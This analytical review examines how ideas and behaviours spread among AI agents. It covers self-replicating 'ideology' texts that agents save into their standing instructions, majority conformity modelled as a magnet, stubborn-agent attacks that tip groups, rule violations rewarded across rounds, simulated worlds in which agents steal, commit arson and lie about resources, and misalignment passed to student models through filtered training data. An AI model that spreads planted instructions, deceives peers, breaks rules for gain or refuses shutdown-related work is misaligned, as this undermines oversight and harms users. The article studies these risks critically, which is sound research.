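Some ideologies did last for ten hops. They relied on agents copying text word for word, and Papadopoulos and colleagues compare them to a quine, a computer program that outputs its own source code. Copying a file is easy for an agent, but for an ideology to spread this way, the carrier has to bring up the subject and send the whole text rather than a summary. The newcomer then has to agree and save the text unchanged in a place where it will have an effect after the next wipe.

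The last condition was important. In the experiments on harmful acts, 88% of infected agents had stored the idea in their standing instructions, and they infected their next partner in 55% of meetings. Agents that had stored it in another file infected their next partner in only 17%. The difference was mostly because these agents failed to pass the idea on in 68% of meetings, compared with 23% for agents that had it in their standing instructions. After a wipe, they often overlooked the file or ignored what it said.

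Real agents may not be able to rewrite their own standing instructions, and they may meet less often or have much more other text to attend to. A text that spreads well in one setting can also fail in another. When the researchers moved six ideologies from the coding team to the chain without adapting them, two failed to reach the first newcomer and one lasted only a few hops. The other three lasted all ten hops, but they showed only faintly in the agents' answers and tended to fade further.

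The successful texts also shared a mystical, science-fiction style, with frequent talk of consciousness, persistence and resonance. This style came largely from the language model that wrote the texts, not from selection. When the researchers asked the same model for new texts and did no selection, most of these themes were about as common. The style may still have helped somewhat, because removing it made the texts less effective on average, especially the harmful ones.

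### New values or a new role

None of these experiments changed a model's weights, so anything the agents acquired was in their context or files. The questions about ideology meet two of the conditions for showing that an agent has adopted a value, because they set a new task and offer no reward. One agent that carried the AI welfare idea declined to give advice on shutting down the outdated agents, a request nobody had told it to expect. But the idea was still in its context. The agent cited files it had just read to explain its refusal, and there is no sign that it would have refused without them.

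The other studies offer even less evidence that agents adopted values. Seckin and colleagues told their agents to play a character and then asked what the character would do. In the games, the players' own instructions probably contributed to their antisocial answers. When Chang and colleagues repeated the instruction to be competitive throughout the game, antisocial scores rose further in three of the four models, as one would expect if the answers partly reflected an assigned role.

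These agents were most likely following text, as a role or an instruction, and did not acquire values that would outlast it. An agent that is only playing a role can still delete a user's files, but its behaviour is easier to undo than a change in values would be. Some infected agents rewrote their own standing instructions to remove the idea after one conversation with a partner that recognised it.

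## Experiments on conformity in large groups

The self-spreading ideas came in texts written to persuade, but an agent may also go along with others simply because there are many of them. To measure this, researchers have shown agents only a list of what the rest of the group has chosen.

### Agreement on a meaningless choice

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) asked groups of agents to choose between two meaningless letters. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. At the start, half the agents supported each letter. The researchers picked one agent at a time, showed it the letter each of the others supported, and asked which it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous choice. No instruction or reward encouraged them to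 agree.

Let $m$ be the balance of opinion, which is the share of the group that supports option A minus the share that supports option B. It is 1 when everyone supports A, 0 when the group is evenly split and −1 when everyone supports B. In nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose A was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\big].$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the majority influences an agent. At $\beta = 0$, an agent chooses at random. At $\beta = 2$, an agent that sees 75% of the others supporting A chooses A 88% of the time, which is more than A's share of support, as conformist copying requires.

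Physicists use the same rule for the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the way most others do while heat disturbs the alignment. A high $\beta$ corresponds to a cold magnet. The magnet's temperature is largely unrelated to a language model's temperature setting, which barely changed the curve.

A group forms a lasting majority only if $\beta$, the strength of the pull toward the majority, exceeds 1, and unanimity takes a stronger pull. In a unanimous group of $N$ agents, each agent strays with probability $1/(1+e^{2\beta})$, or roughly $e^{-2\beta}$, so about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ agents disagree with the rest at any time. That number is below one only if $\beta$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

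For most models, $\beta$ fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which it practically never reached full agreement. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. More capable models generally followed the majority more closely, so current models may reach full agreement in even larger groups.

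Agreeing on a letter is harmless, and agents that work together often need to make the same choice. But ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* points out that coding agents could keep choosing an inefficient function just because it is already common in the code.

### A majority against the model's leaning

Models have preferences on many questions. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested whether a majority could override these preferences by repeating the procedure with opposed opinions. Each group had 50 agents running on one model. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, such as gun control against gun rights. Agents had to reply with only the opinion, and the researchers switched off or minimized reasoning in models that could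 reason before answering.

One pair was "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". Groups running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, always moved to self-identification when they started evenly split. When 70% to 80% of the agents started with biological sex classification, some groups returned to self-identification and others adopted biological sex classification completely. At 90%, almost all groups settled on biological sex classification. But the starting majority did not always matter. Gemma groups returned to favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels from every starting point, and groups running on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B always returned to self-identification.

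To describe such cases, the researchers added the model's own leaning $h$ to the rule:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\big\}.$$

The leaning $h$ has the same units as $m$, and an agent is undecided when $m = -h$. For instance, if $h = 0.2$, a 60% majority for B cancels the model's leaning towards A.

Counting A as 1 and B as −1, an agent's average choice is $2P(m) - 1$. The balance stops moving when this equals the current balance:

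$$m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)].$$

Suppose the model leans towards A, so that $h$ is positive. One solution always has most agents supporting A. If $\beta$ is above 1 and $h$ is small enough, there are two more solutions, both with most agents supporting B. One is a stable state, and the other is a tipping point that separates it from the state favouring A. With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, the group can settle with 99% of agents supporting A or with 97% supporting B, and the tipping point is at 60% support for B.

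A stronger leaning moves the tipping point and the hostile state closer together until they merge and vanish. When they merge, the curve $\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$ just touches the line $m$, so both have the same slope. The slope of the curve is $\beta(1-m^2)$ and that of the line is 1, which gives $m = -\sqrt{1-1/\beta}$. Putting this back into the equilibrium condition and solving for $h$ yields the largest leaning that a hostile majority can override:

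$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}.$$

For $\beta = 2$, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so $h_c = 0.707 - 0.441$, or about 0.27. An agent with this leaning chooses A 74% of the time when the group is evenly split. At $\beta = 3$, $h_c$ rises to 0.43, and an agent with that leaning would choose A 93% of the time in the same situation. A clear preference therefore gives little protection against a strong pull from the majority.

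More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in this trapped region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B followed the majority less closely and had fewer trapped pairs. To test the boundary directly, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavoured. Groups inside the predicted region tended to stay there, while those outside it returned to the model's preference.

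The percentages depend on the wording of the question. The S-shape remained across five versions of the prompt, but some pairs could cross the boundary. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the leaning tended to shrink as the group grew, while $\beta$ stayed level or rose slightly, which suggests that larger groups could be easier to trap. The earlier study, which tested different models, had found that $\beta$ usually fell.

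### Groups that stay tipped

If a group has two stable states, outsiders may be able to push it into the other state, where it stays after they leave. De Marzo and colleagues tested this with stubborn agents, which supported the same opinion whatever the others did. They added 35 of them to 50 ordinary Gemma agents that had settled on gender self-identification. The ordinary agents switched to biological sex classification and kept that position after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, the group returned to its original position once the stubborn agents left, even when there were 225 of them to 50 ordinary agents.

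Each agent in the tipped group, with no memory of the stubborn agents, saw a majority for the new opinion and chose it too, which added to the majority that the next agent saw. Physicists call this dependence on the past *hysteresis*. A magnet shows it too when it stays magnetised after the magnetising field is gone.

The 35 stubborn agents made up 41% of the enlarged group, and the 225 made up 82%. In other tests, also with 50 ordinary agents, the researchers gradually changed the number of stubborn agents from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. On average, the groups flipped close to the points the theory predicted.

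The theory needs only a small change to include stubborn agents. Let there be $z$ of them for every ordinary agent, all supporting $s = 1$ or $s = -1$, and let $M$ be the balance of the whole group. Then

$$(1+z)M = \tanh[\beta(M+h)] + zs.$$

The group tips when $z$ is large enough to make the group's current state vanish. With 50 ordinary agents, $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, this takes 15 stubborn agents pushing against the leaning. Six stubborn agents on the other side are then enough to bring the group back, because the leaning now helps them. Restoring the group can therefore take fewer agents than tipping it, but somebody has to notice that it has tipped.

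De Marzo and colleagues add that stubborn agents can sometimes tip a group even when their share is below 10%. By their formula, an attack this small works only if the leaning is small and the majority pull is fairly weak. With no leaning, five stubborn agents can tip 50 others at $\beta = 1.5$, but it takes 10 at $\beta = 2$ and 17 at $\beta = 3$. Chance fluctuations could lower these numbers somewhat.

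However, an attacker might not need that many agents, because each agent responds to the majority it sees. A few agents that post far more than the rest could look like a majority. An attacker could even show a single agent a list of opinions from an invented group.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) casts doubt on whether small minorities can capture a group. Making 10% of the agents stubborn moved the group's average opinion by at most 0.15, but often prevented consensus. The rate of consensus fell from 100% to 0% with a Llama model and from 90.7% to 16.7% with a model of 3 billion parameters, but only from 100% to 83.3% with Gemma-4B. The small shift in opinion fits the thresholds above, most of which exceed 10%. The loss of consensus fits the magnet model less well, because in that model a minority too small to tip a group usually leaves most of the other agents' opinions unchanged.

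### What "misalignment" means in these experiments

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when interaction leads it away from the opinion it would normally settle on. The term usually refers to a conflict with what developers and users intended. Six of their pairs were everyday preferences such as coffee versus tea, so a group that normally settles on tea would count as misaligned if it got stuck on coffee.

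Most of the other pairs are contested political questions, on which developers may not want a model to take any side. A group that has tipped on gun control has moved away from the model's usual answer, which is a failure only if developers intended that answer. The paper's statement that a tipped population "would systematically deviate from human values" does not follow from the experiment.

The claim that the agents were "individually aligned" also needs qualification, because the researchers estimated $h$, the agents' leaning, while the agents were looking at a list of other agents' opinions. An agent asked alone might answer differently.

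The agents also had little reason to resist, since they had no earlier position to defend, no arguments to weigh and no consequences to consider. The prompt gives an agent only a list of names and opinions and asks which opinion it wants to support, so the agent may take the list as a hint about the expected answer. Agents that write code or handle money have instructions and a task to guide them, and their leaning against fraud may be far above $h_c$. The renewable energy result shows that leanings this strong exist, but the experiment did not measure leanings against misconduct.

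Conformity can also lead agents to give answers that are plainly wrong. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted classic visual tests of human conformity for models that can process images. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that models that did very well alone on a simple visual test began to give wrong answers under peer pressure. The size of the effect varied with the number of peers, whether they were unanimous, how hard the task was and where the opinions came from. These errors are better evidence of harm than a change of view on a political question, because the right answer is known.

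### Conventions that no agent preferred

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how a majority forms in groups that start without one. Agents met in random pairs, and each named a letter from a list. They gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five meetings but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

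Groups of 24 agents agreed on a single letter with all four models tested, and within about 15 rounds with three of them. This is less surprising than the agreement in the magnet experiments, because here agents earned a reward for matching their partner's letter.

When Llama 3.1 70B had to choose between Q and M with no memory of earlier meetings, it picked M 51% of the time, not a significant preference. Yet all 40 groups of agents running on it settled on M. Under random drift, about half would have settled on each letter.

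Ashery and colleagues traced the difference to how agents responded to repeated failure. Agents almost always kept their letter after a match and switched to their partner's after one mismatch, which favored neither letter. But after failing with M and then with Q, agents went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This gave M a small lead, which grew as agents met M more often in successful rounds, until everyone used it.

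The group thus developed a preference that no agent had at the start. The cause was a quirk in the shared model that appeared only after agents had built up certain memories. A test of a single agent with an empty memory would have missed it. A preference for the letter M is harmless, but the same process could in principle favour a bad working habit over a good one.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many committed agents, which always used the other letter, were needed to overturn an established convention. The table gives this number and its share of the whole group. The favoured letter is the one that usually won when groups started afresh.

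| Model | Group size | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Comparable experiments with people support a threshold of about 25% for a committed minority to overturn a group's convention. The AI agents had no common threshold. A single committed agent could overturn one convention, while another changed only when two thirds of the group opposed it. With Llama 3.1 70B, groups that started on the weaker letter abandoned it even without any committed agents. These numbers are rough, since each rests on ten runs, or three for Llama 3. For most models, a group counted as overturned only if it switched within 30 rounds, so fewer committed agents might succeed given more time.

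### The effect of group size

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the same game to study the effects of group size. They tested four models and replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, most of which had social meaning, such as "her" and "his".

Running live models in the largest groups would have been too expensive, so the researchers simulated them. With two words to choose from and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, then ran the simulations from these probabilities. The results closely matched those from live models.

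In groups of 24, interaction strengthened some of the models' existing preferences, reversed others, and created preferences where single agents were neutral. The direction also depended on the model. Single agents had almost the same tendencies on "her" and "his" across models, but groups running Qwen or Phi models settled on "her", while those running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his".

The effect did not grow in proportion to group size. When choosing between "White" and "African", GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and only groups of six or more reversed this preference. Someone who tested one Llama agent, or a group of five, would have predicted the wrong outcome for a larger group.

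Small groups are less predictable because a few chance matches at the start can decide the result. In larger groups this chance averages out, as it does when agents copy successful agents, and the systematic tendencies in the model's responses determine the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The exception was large Llama groups, which often failed to agree on two word pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more".

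For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents with memory $k$, and let $P_k(i,j)$ be the probability that an agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$. Then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j).$$

The negative term counts agents that leave memory $k$ when they meet someone, and the sum counts those that enter it. A state in which everyone uses one word is always a solution, so the important question is whether the group returns to that state after a small disturbance.

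The paper also uses the word "misalignment", but explicitly defines it as a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values. The prompt asked the model to predict another player's choice, partly to avoid triggering its safety training. The word the model chose is therefore weak evidence of what it would say or do when speaking for itself.

Flint and colleagues' finding that large groups settle predictably is compatible with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that the outcome for trapped groups depended on where they began. Flint and colleagues started every agent with an empty memory, while the trapped groups started with a hostile majority. For some pairs of words, the equation has two stable states, and a new large group reaches the favoured one because of how it starts. A group of the same size that already uses the other word could keep using it.

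## Simulated societies and agents that revise themselves

Agents in the conformity experiments could settle on a choice that none of them had preferred, but they had little at stake. In longer simulations, agents earn and spend resources, remember what happened, and sometimes die or leave successors. Misconduct can then spread even if researchers don't plant an example of it. An agent that profits from breaking a rule has a reason to break it again, and any agent that sees the profit has a reason to copy it.

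This makes imitation harder to prove, because agents may each learn independently that breaking a rule brings rewards. None of the simulations below fully isolates imitation by holding the rewards fixed and varying only what agents see of one another.

### Cooperation across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied succession with the donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives more than the giver lost. The agents with the most resources at the end of each generation survived into the next, and newcomers formed their strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that cooperation in this game differed between models. Being able to punish others at a cost to themselves helped one model's agents keep cooperating.

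The design combines selection with success-biased copying, so a change in generosity could come from the survival rule or from what newcomers learn. These two effects correspond to the two terms of the Price equation. Showing newcomers the strategies of randomly chosen agents instead of the richest would help separate them.

Other work found that cooperation among agents is fragile. As Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise, Piatti and colleagues (2024) had agents share a resource, and 43 of 45 combinations of model and scenario ended in collapse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) let agents join an institution that could punish free riders. Models that reason before answering often stayed out and free-rode, while some models without reasoning joined and cooperated.

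### Rewarded violations

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose that agents that learn from their results can lose the good behaviour they acquired in training. They suggest that rewards for an agent's own violations may gradually weaken its training, or that the agent may copy violations that worked for others.

On the first path, an agent $\mathcal{M}$ starts with an empty history $\mathcal{H}_0$. In round $r$ it reads its history, makes a decision $d_r$ and receives feedback $R_r$, and both go into its record:

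$$\mathcal{H}_r = \mathcal{H}_{r-1} \cup \{(d_r, R_r)\}.$$

"Self-evolution" in these tests therefore means a growing record in the agent's context, not a change to the network's weights.

Han and colleagues wrote 16 everyday situations in which breaking a rule pays slightly more than following it. In one, a taxi driver earns $13 a day on a fast route and $12 on the slow route that the platform requires. The instructions are to maximise income, and they describe the platform's review schedule as uncertain. A driver that takes the fast route then learns that it was not caught.

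The researchers tested two small open models on 64 such prompts, before and after training them to follow the rules. One training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of better and worse answers. The other, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the percentage of decisions that broke the rule in each round.

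| Round | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with DPO | Qwen3-8B with GRPO | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B with DPO | Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.2 | 29.7 | 23.4 | 50.0 | 18.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 64.1 | 35.9 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 51.6 | 34.4 | 42.2 | 65.6 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 70.3 | 40.6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 56.3 | 40.6 | 46.9 | 70.3 | 42.2 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 57.8 | 43.8 | 46.9 | 73.4 | 45.3 | 20.3 |

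Violations rose in all six cases, but the training kept more of its benefit than Han and colleagues suggest. They write that the DPO version of Llama nearly lost the benefit of its training, because its final violation rate of 45.3% is close to the untrained model's initial rate of 50.0%. But the untrained model's final rate was 73.4%. Compared with the untrained model at the same round, DPO lowered Llama's violation rate by 31 percentage points at the start and 28 at the end, and GRPO lowered it by 42 points at the start and 53 at the end. The benefit shrank substantially only for Qwen with GRPO, from 19 points to 11.

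Rewards for past violations also can't explain an agent's first violation, because until then it has been rewarded only for complying. Untrained Llama went from 32 violations in the first round to 41 in the second, so in at least nine cases it broke the rule right after being rewarded for following it.

A simple model shows how the total can still climb. Suppose a compliant agent tries a violation with probability $a$ in each round, and an agent that has just profited from one returns to compliance with probability $b$. The share $x$ of agents breaking the rule then changes as

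$$x' = (1-b)\,x + a(1-x),$$

and approaches $a/(a+b)$. With $a = 10\%$ and $b = 5\%$, it goes from 10% to 18.5%, then to about 26%, and eventually to 67%. Compliant agents never become readier to try a violation, but those that have tried one tend to stay with it.

The agents may keep choosing violations for the extra dollar, or language models may tend to repeat their own earlier choices. A control in which violations paid no more than compliance would distinguish the two explanations. In most cases the rise is gradual, with little sign of a tipping point.

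A second test used mathematics problems. An agent could write code at a cost of three units or reason without it for one. It practised on easy problems, then had to solve hard ones. Use of the coding tool fell from 8% to 2% in the untrained model and to zero in both trained versions. The GRPO version's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%, then fell to 71% and 54%. Han and colleagues partly blame the loss of the tool, but that can account for at most eight of the 29 points lost between the first round and the last. The sample seems very small, since every reported accuracy matches a whole number of correct answers out of 24.

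A later version of the paper, from February 2026, redid this test with explicit rewards. The agent gets 1.2 for a correct answer and loses 0.7 if it uses code or 0.2 if it only reasons. Using code then gives a higher expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than $0.5/1.2$, or 42 percentage points. An agent that can solve 60% of the problems without code can improve by at most 40 points, so it would be right to stop using the tool. The new prompt also requires the agent to draw a lesson from its past results, which pushes it to revise its strategy.

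### Copying a successful group

For the second path, eight agents choose in each of three rounds whether to "collude", and afterwards everyone sees all the choices and the result. If at least $t$ agents collude, every agent's capital is multiplied by $R_{\text{high}}$, whether or not it colluded. Otherwise, the colluders' capital is multiplied by $R_{\text{low}}$, and the others keep what they have, so $R_{\text{normal}} = 1$. In a typical game, $R_{\text{high}}$ is 1.2 and $R_{\text{low}}$ is 0.8.

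Let $m$ be the number of other agents that collude. If $m$ is already $t$ or more, both choices pay the same. Colluding helps an agent only if $m$ is exactly $t-1$, and costs it money if $m$ is smaller. An agent that cares about its expected capital in the next round should therefore collude only if

$$\frac{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{normal}}}{R_{\text{normal}}-R_{\text{low}}} > \frac{P(m<t-1)}{P(m=t-1)}.$$

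With a threshold of four, the untrained Qwen model colluded in 43 of 56 first-round decisions (76.8%), compared with 32 (57.1%) after DPO and 20 (35.7%) after GRPO. Each total covers seven games with eight first-round decisions per game. Collusion increased over the rounds when the threshold was two or four, but at six or eight, early failures reduced it, often to almost nothing by the third round. The size of the reward mattered less than the threshold, except in borderline cases.

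In one game with the GRPO model and a threshold of four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven and then to all eight. The agents that held out in the first round had earned the same 20% as the colluders, so a holdout would gain nothing by joining if the others repeated their choices. One of these agents noted the five colluders and wrote that others might be thinking the same. This game is the study's best evidence of social influence. But the agents saw the group's success along with its choices, and a holdout might have joined in case others dropped out. Showing agents the choices without the result would be a cleaner test of imitation.

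The example also shows little about misconduct. Agents are invited to invest in a shared public pool and, after a success, are told that cooperation succeeded. The prompt never mentions collusion. Nobody outside the group loses anything, and the supposedly aligned choice is to keep one's money. The result shows that a few rounds of experience can override a trained preference for an arbitrary option, but agents might be much more reluctant to join a conspiracy that harmed someone.

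The later version kept this game and added a negotiation over a city's night-time noise limit. Agents representing bars or residents proposed limits and scored one another's proposals, and the scores determined how much each proposal counted. Agents were told that giving opponents low scores was advantageous but that their comments had to sound objective, so they could gain from misconduct here too. They also saw what the others had proposed and earned, so this test could not separate the effects of imitation and reward either.

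### Communities with assigned values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, assigned values to agents and varied how many agents held them. Their simulation, called CIVA, is a community of 25 agents running on GPT-4o. Each day, every resident chooses one of three factories to work in. Residents can also send messages, explore, give resources away or attack one another. They need about one unit of resources a day and die without it. A factory with capacity $C$ and $n$ workers produces

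$$R = \frac{C}{1+e^{-0.3(n-6)}},$$

which its workers share equally.

These rules make the residents rivals. The three capacities add up to 25 units, and no factory ever reaches its full capacity, so unless factories merge, the community can't feed all its original members for long. Workers also get slightly more when a co-worker dies, because each worker's share falls whenever another joins. With eight workers, each gets 8.1% of the factory's capacity, and with four, each gets 8.9%.

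Zhang and colleagues used prompts to emphasise or remove one value at a time, drawn from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten. When every agent lacked benevolence or security, the population quickly collapsed. Emphasising power or stimulation kept it small. Removing tradition led to a brief boom, and changing the agents' regard for conformity had almost no effect.

The researchers then applied some of these changes to 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the agents. Average population changed abruptly when they removed benevolence from about 25% of agents, and when they emphasised power in about 75%. For most values, changing half the agents had a disproportionately large effect. These thresholds are approximate because the tested levels were 25 percentage points apart. Measures of cooperation, fairness and communication changed little when up to 25% of agents were altered and changed most above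 70%, so a community's population could suffer before its social life visibly changed.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated the population below which a community tended to collapse. In ordinary communities, the stable population was 19.0 residents above this threshold. The margin fell to 5.4 without benevolence and rose to 21.4 without tradition. The paper also reports a drop to 11.2 without power, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that emphasising power harms communities.

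Emphasising power correlated with more betrayal and deception (0.87 for each). In one community without benevolence, an agent picked out a weaker neighbour and sent it reassuring messages before attacking it. GPT-5 classified the behaviour in the logs, so these correlations depend partly on another language model's judgement.

None of this requires one agent's values to pass to another. A minority that attacks its neighbours can ruin a community without converting anyone. The main results describe whole communities, whereas a test for transmission would check whether the unaltered agents became more aggressive as the share of altered ones grew. The general pattern also appeared with a Mistral model, but with different thresholds. The prompts fix the agents' values, so the experiment can't show how values would drift if agents could revise them.

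### The virtual worlds in the news

*Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, November 2026) describes virtual worlds that ended very differently depending on which model ran the inhabitants. The original report is *Emergence World* (2026), by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at the company Emergence AI. The inhabitants had live news and weather and some internet access, although Yetman calls the environments closed.

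Each of five worlds began with the same ten characters and was meant to run for 15 days. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The agents had lasting memories and more than 120 tools, and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. Their energy fell constantly, recharging it cost credits, and an agent that ran out died. The table combines the report's figures with Yetman's crime counts for the single-model worlds. The last two columns show violations as a share of a model's actions.

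| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Rate among its own kind | Rate in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 | – | – |

The inhabitants of the Grok world all died within four days, but crime may not have been the cause. The most violent world kept all its members, while the nearly crime-free GPT-5-mini world died out. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the published logs and found that the deaths appeared to come from lack of energy.

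The number of runs is unclear. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each world several times with similar overall outcomes, but they don't say how many times, and they report only one representative run of each. Hyland-Wood and colleagues count only five runs in total. When they rebuilt the world with a newer Grok model and left its rules unenforced, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33 across three runs, so single runs are a poor basis for comparing models. The original worlds also used cheaper models rather than each developer's best.

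The rules gave agents reasons to misbehave. Each agent started with three credits, but a thief could take up to ten, and nobody enforced the laws. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to regain influence, though it also described physical violence as criminal. One character, Anchor, had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. In the rebuilt world, Anchor committed 90% of the crimes in one study and 86% in another. The Claude agents had the same prompts and committed no crimes, so the prompts don't explain the difference between models. They probably did increase the violence, however.

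The Claude world was less honest than one would guess from its crime count. Its agents sometimes told one another that they had no credits and would shut down without help, when the ledger showed they had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false claims, more than in any other world, though one lie told to five agents counts as five. The agents had also passed a law requiring public claims to be testable, and some then planned to spread statements they knew were false to test how the population would respond. This may be a case of group drift, in which a rule meant to promote honesty gave agents a justification for deceiving one another.

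### Influence in the mixed world

Akkil and colleagues argue that agents adopted the norms of those around them, which they call "normative drift". Their main evidence is that Grok agents broke rules about a tenth as often in the mixed world as they did among other Grok agents, while Claude agents began to break a few. Euronews (2026) also highlighted the Claude agents' crimes.

The Grok comparison doesn't isolate the influence of neighbours, because the characters changed as well. Grok ran all ten characters in its own world but only three, not including Anchor, in the mixed world, so part of the drop could come from losing the characters most inclined to conflict. Akkil and colleagues reply that behaviour followed the model more than the role. They point to Kade, a character whose job was to take risks. Kade's violation rate was 3.6% when Grok ran it in the Grok world and 0.07% when Claude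 ran it in the mixed world. This shows that the model matters, but a test of social influence would have to keep the model and the character fixed and change only the neighbours.

One such comparison is possible for Kade, because Claude ran it in both worlds. Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions among other Claude agents, but broke rules three times in 4,122 actions in the mixed world. A Gemini agent there named Flora began burning buildings on the fourth day. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

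Kade's surroundings clearly influenced it, but its rule-breaking looks like retaliation rather than imitation. It had lived alongside arson for six days before it broke a rule, it never set a fire, and it acted only against the agent that had burned its home. Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed world, lived among the same criminals and committed no crimes.

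## Traits passed on through training data

Han and colleagues' "self-evolving" agents changed only through a growing record in their context, but training data can also pass a trait into the weights of later models.

In *distillation*, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, for instance to get similar abilities at a lower cost. Developers commonly filter the teacher's output first, hoping to keep the student from picking up certain traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up a teacher's trait even when the filtered data do not show it.

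### Owls in number sequences

Cloud and colleagues gave a model, the teacher, a trait, either through its instructions or by fine-tuning it. The teacher then generated one narrow kind of data, such as continuations of number sequences, code, or reasoning about maths problems. The researchers removed everything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. They then asked the student questions to test whether it had the trait.

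In the best-known version of the experiment, researchers told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". Student models trained on such lists named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version of the paper that *Nature* published that April. This control is important because training on numbers could itself change which animals a model names.

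Misalignment passed to students in the same way. In one test, a misaligned teacher wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to questions. In another test, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning for maths problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and showed no misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

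These students misbehaved on new tasks, with no examples of misbehavior in their context and no reward for it. This is much stronger evidence that they adopted a value than anything from the experiments on copied cheating. But the students did not imitate their teacher in the ordinary sense, because their training data contained no examples of it choosing an owl or giving a harmful answer.

Cloud and colleagues also checked whether their filters had missed clues to the trait. They read many examples, asked language models to look for it, and put the data in a model's context instead of training on it. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

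The effect also depended on the base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved network. The base model should have mattered much less if the numbers had contained a clue about owls that any model could use.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher model and a student model start from the same weights, a sufficiently small training step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher. This holds for any inputs, even ones unrelated to the trait.

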